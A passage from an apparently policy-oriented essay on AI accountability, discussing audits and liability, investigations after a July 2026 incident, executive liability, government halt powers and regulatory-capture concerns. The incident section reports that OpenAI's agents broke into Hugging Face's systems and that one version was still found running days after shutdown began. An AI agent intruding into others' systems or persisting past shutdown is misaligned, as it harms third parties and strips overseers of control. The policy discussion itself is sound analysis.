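| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

Easier switching helps, but the audit makes the larger difference. An audit less than half as strong as the one in the last row would also have been enough. Liability that depends on the harm itself, which the vendor cannot reduce by keeping poor records, carries similar weight in the model. Burnat and Davidson consider the Product Liability Directive close to this kind of liability but not identical, because an injured person still has to prove her case.

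The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one vendor and one period, everyone knows the initial risk, and each unit of effort reduces that risk by the same amount. The vendor correctly predicts how its customer will respond, reputation plays no separate role, and the audit is independent. Burnat and Davidson recommend testing the model's predictions on real cases, such as customers who change suppliers. The model still helps show why a higher fine may achieve little if the company controls most of the evidence.

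### Inquiries after the July 2026 incident

Public investigators can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to withhold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a US Senate subcommittee, the FTC and a coalition of state attorneys general opened inquiries, as did individual attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues described these inquiries as ongoing in early November. California's attorney general had served a subpoena, and Florida's had asked a court for a temporary injunction.

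Under Bovens's definition, OpenAI already faces possible consequences, even though an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. The inquiries also provide an outside forum that can ask OpenAI about the decisions its published account did not explain, especially why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add some later decisions that investigators could examine. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July or stop training and inference until 25 July. On 29 July it found one last version still running. There may be good technical reasons for the delay. Without needing a theory of what the agents wanted, an investigator could ask who knew which systems were running, who had authority to switch them off, and why it took nine days to find the last one.

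### Personal liability

If investigators find fault, the company will probably pay any penalty. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that this is not enough. Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He says that a corporate fine is often a small fraction of a company's value, so executives who stand to make billions from a decision can treat the fine as an expense. In the supplement industry, the law made him personally responsible for what his company sold, and he credits this with keeping him alert to risks that weren't on any checklist.

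He would hold executives liable if they know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems from regulators. He does not want to punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis's evidence is mostly his own experience, but American law offers some support. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court upheld in 1975, prosecutors can charge managers of food and drug companies over safety violations they had the authority to prevent, even without proof that they knew about them. Requiring that proof would give executives a reason to avoid finding out about violations. Tsetis expects personal liability to bring problems to leaders earlier, but it could just as easily make staff stop putting problems in writing, unless leaders are also held responsible for warnings they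 should have made sure to receive.

A law could also target the wrong person. If it applied to the safety manager who signed a form but not to the executive who set the release date, it would create another moral crumple zone.

### The power to halt a system

An order to stop can prevent further harm, whereas compensation and penalties come after harm has occurred. Authorities already have this power over some ordinary uses of AI. In 2023 the FTC obtained an agreement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after the technology had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The Robodebt commission proposed a similar, smaller-scale measure, recommending that the agency normally suspend recovery of a debt while someone disputes it. A rule like this would let the claimant keep paying her rent while a reviewer looked at the two wage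 returns.

Anthropic and its chief executive have proposed two versions of a government power to stop the most powerful models. The first is in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

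Dario Amodei outlined the second version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's outline applies earlier because it covers training, so it could cover unreleased systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The leaked bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, which may decide the outcome given current evidence. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a government that has to prove danger will lose. METR concluded in October that Anthropic had not confidently ruled out misalignment, but this is very different from proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

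The court requirement guards against an administration blocking a company's model for political reasons, or a cautious official stopping a useful one on thin evidence. A compromise would let officials order a short halt and require them to justify it to a judge within days. Amodei's waiting period would avoid part of this problem because it would apply automatically, without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. It would also give evaluators much more time than the six days that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices.

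### Delay, secrecy and the advantage of size

Critics of liability often say it comes too late, and Robodebt supports them. Some victims will wait until at least 2028 for payment, and no payment can help those who died. Defenders usually reply that companies act differently beforehand if they expect to pay, as Character.AI may have done. Deterrence works reasonably well for harms that a company can afford and expects to be held liable for. It fails for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or leave no functioning court, so in those cases someone must have the power to stop the system beforehand.

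Penalties can also discourage disclosure, as they do in Burnat and Davidson's model, where openness produces evidence against the vendor. But a regulator can make reporting a violation cheaper than hiding it. Suppose prevention still costs $2 million and the chance of detection is still 10 per cent, but the fine for a hidden violation is $30 million, so hiding one costs $3 million on average. If the fine for a promptly reported violation is $2.5 million, prevention is the cheapest option and hiding the most expensive. A company that finds a fault too late to prevent a violation would still have a reason to report it. The regulator has to keep its promise of leniency, though, and victims should still receive full compensation.

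The third complaint is that regulation protects large companies from competition. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". An assessment that costs $500,000 would take 10% of annual revenue from a company earning $5 million, but only 0.001% from one earning $50 billion. The concern is fair, particularly when a leading developer drafts the law. Legislators can address much of it by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does, and by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers.

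But exempting every small company would go too far. The vendor of the fraud model might have twelve employees, and its product could still cut off rent money for thousands of people. The vendor's duties should depend mainly on how much the model can harm people. A public body could share the cost of meeting them by providing test data or paying for the audit.
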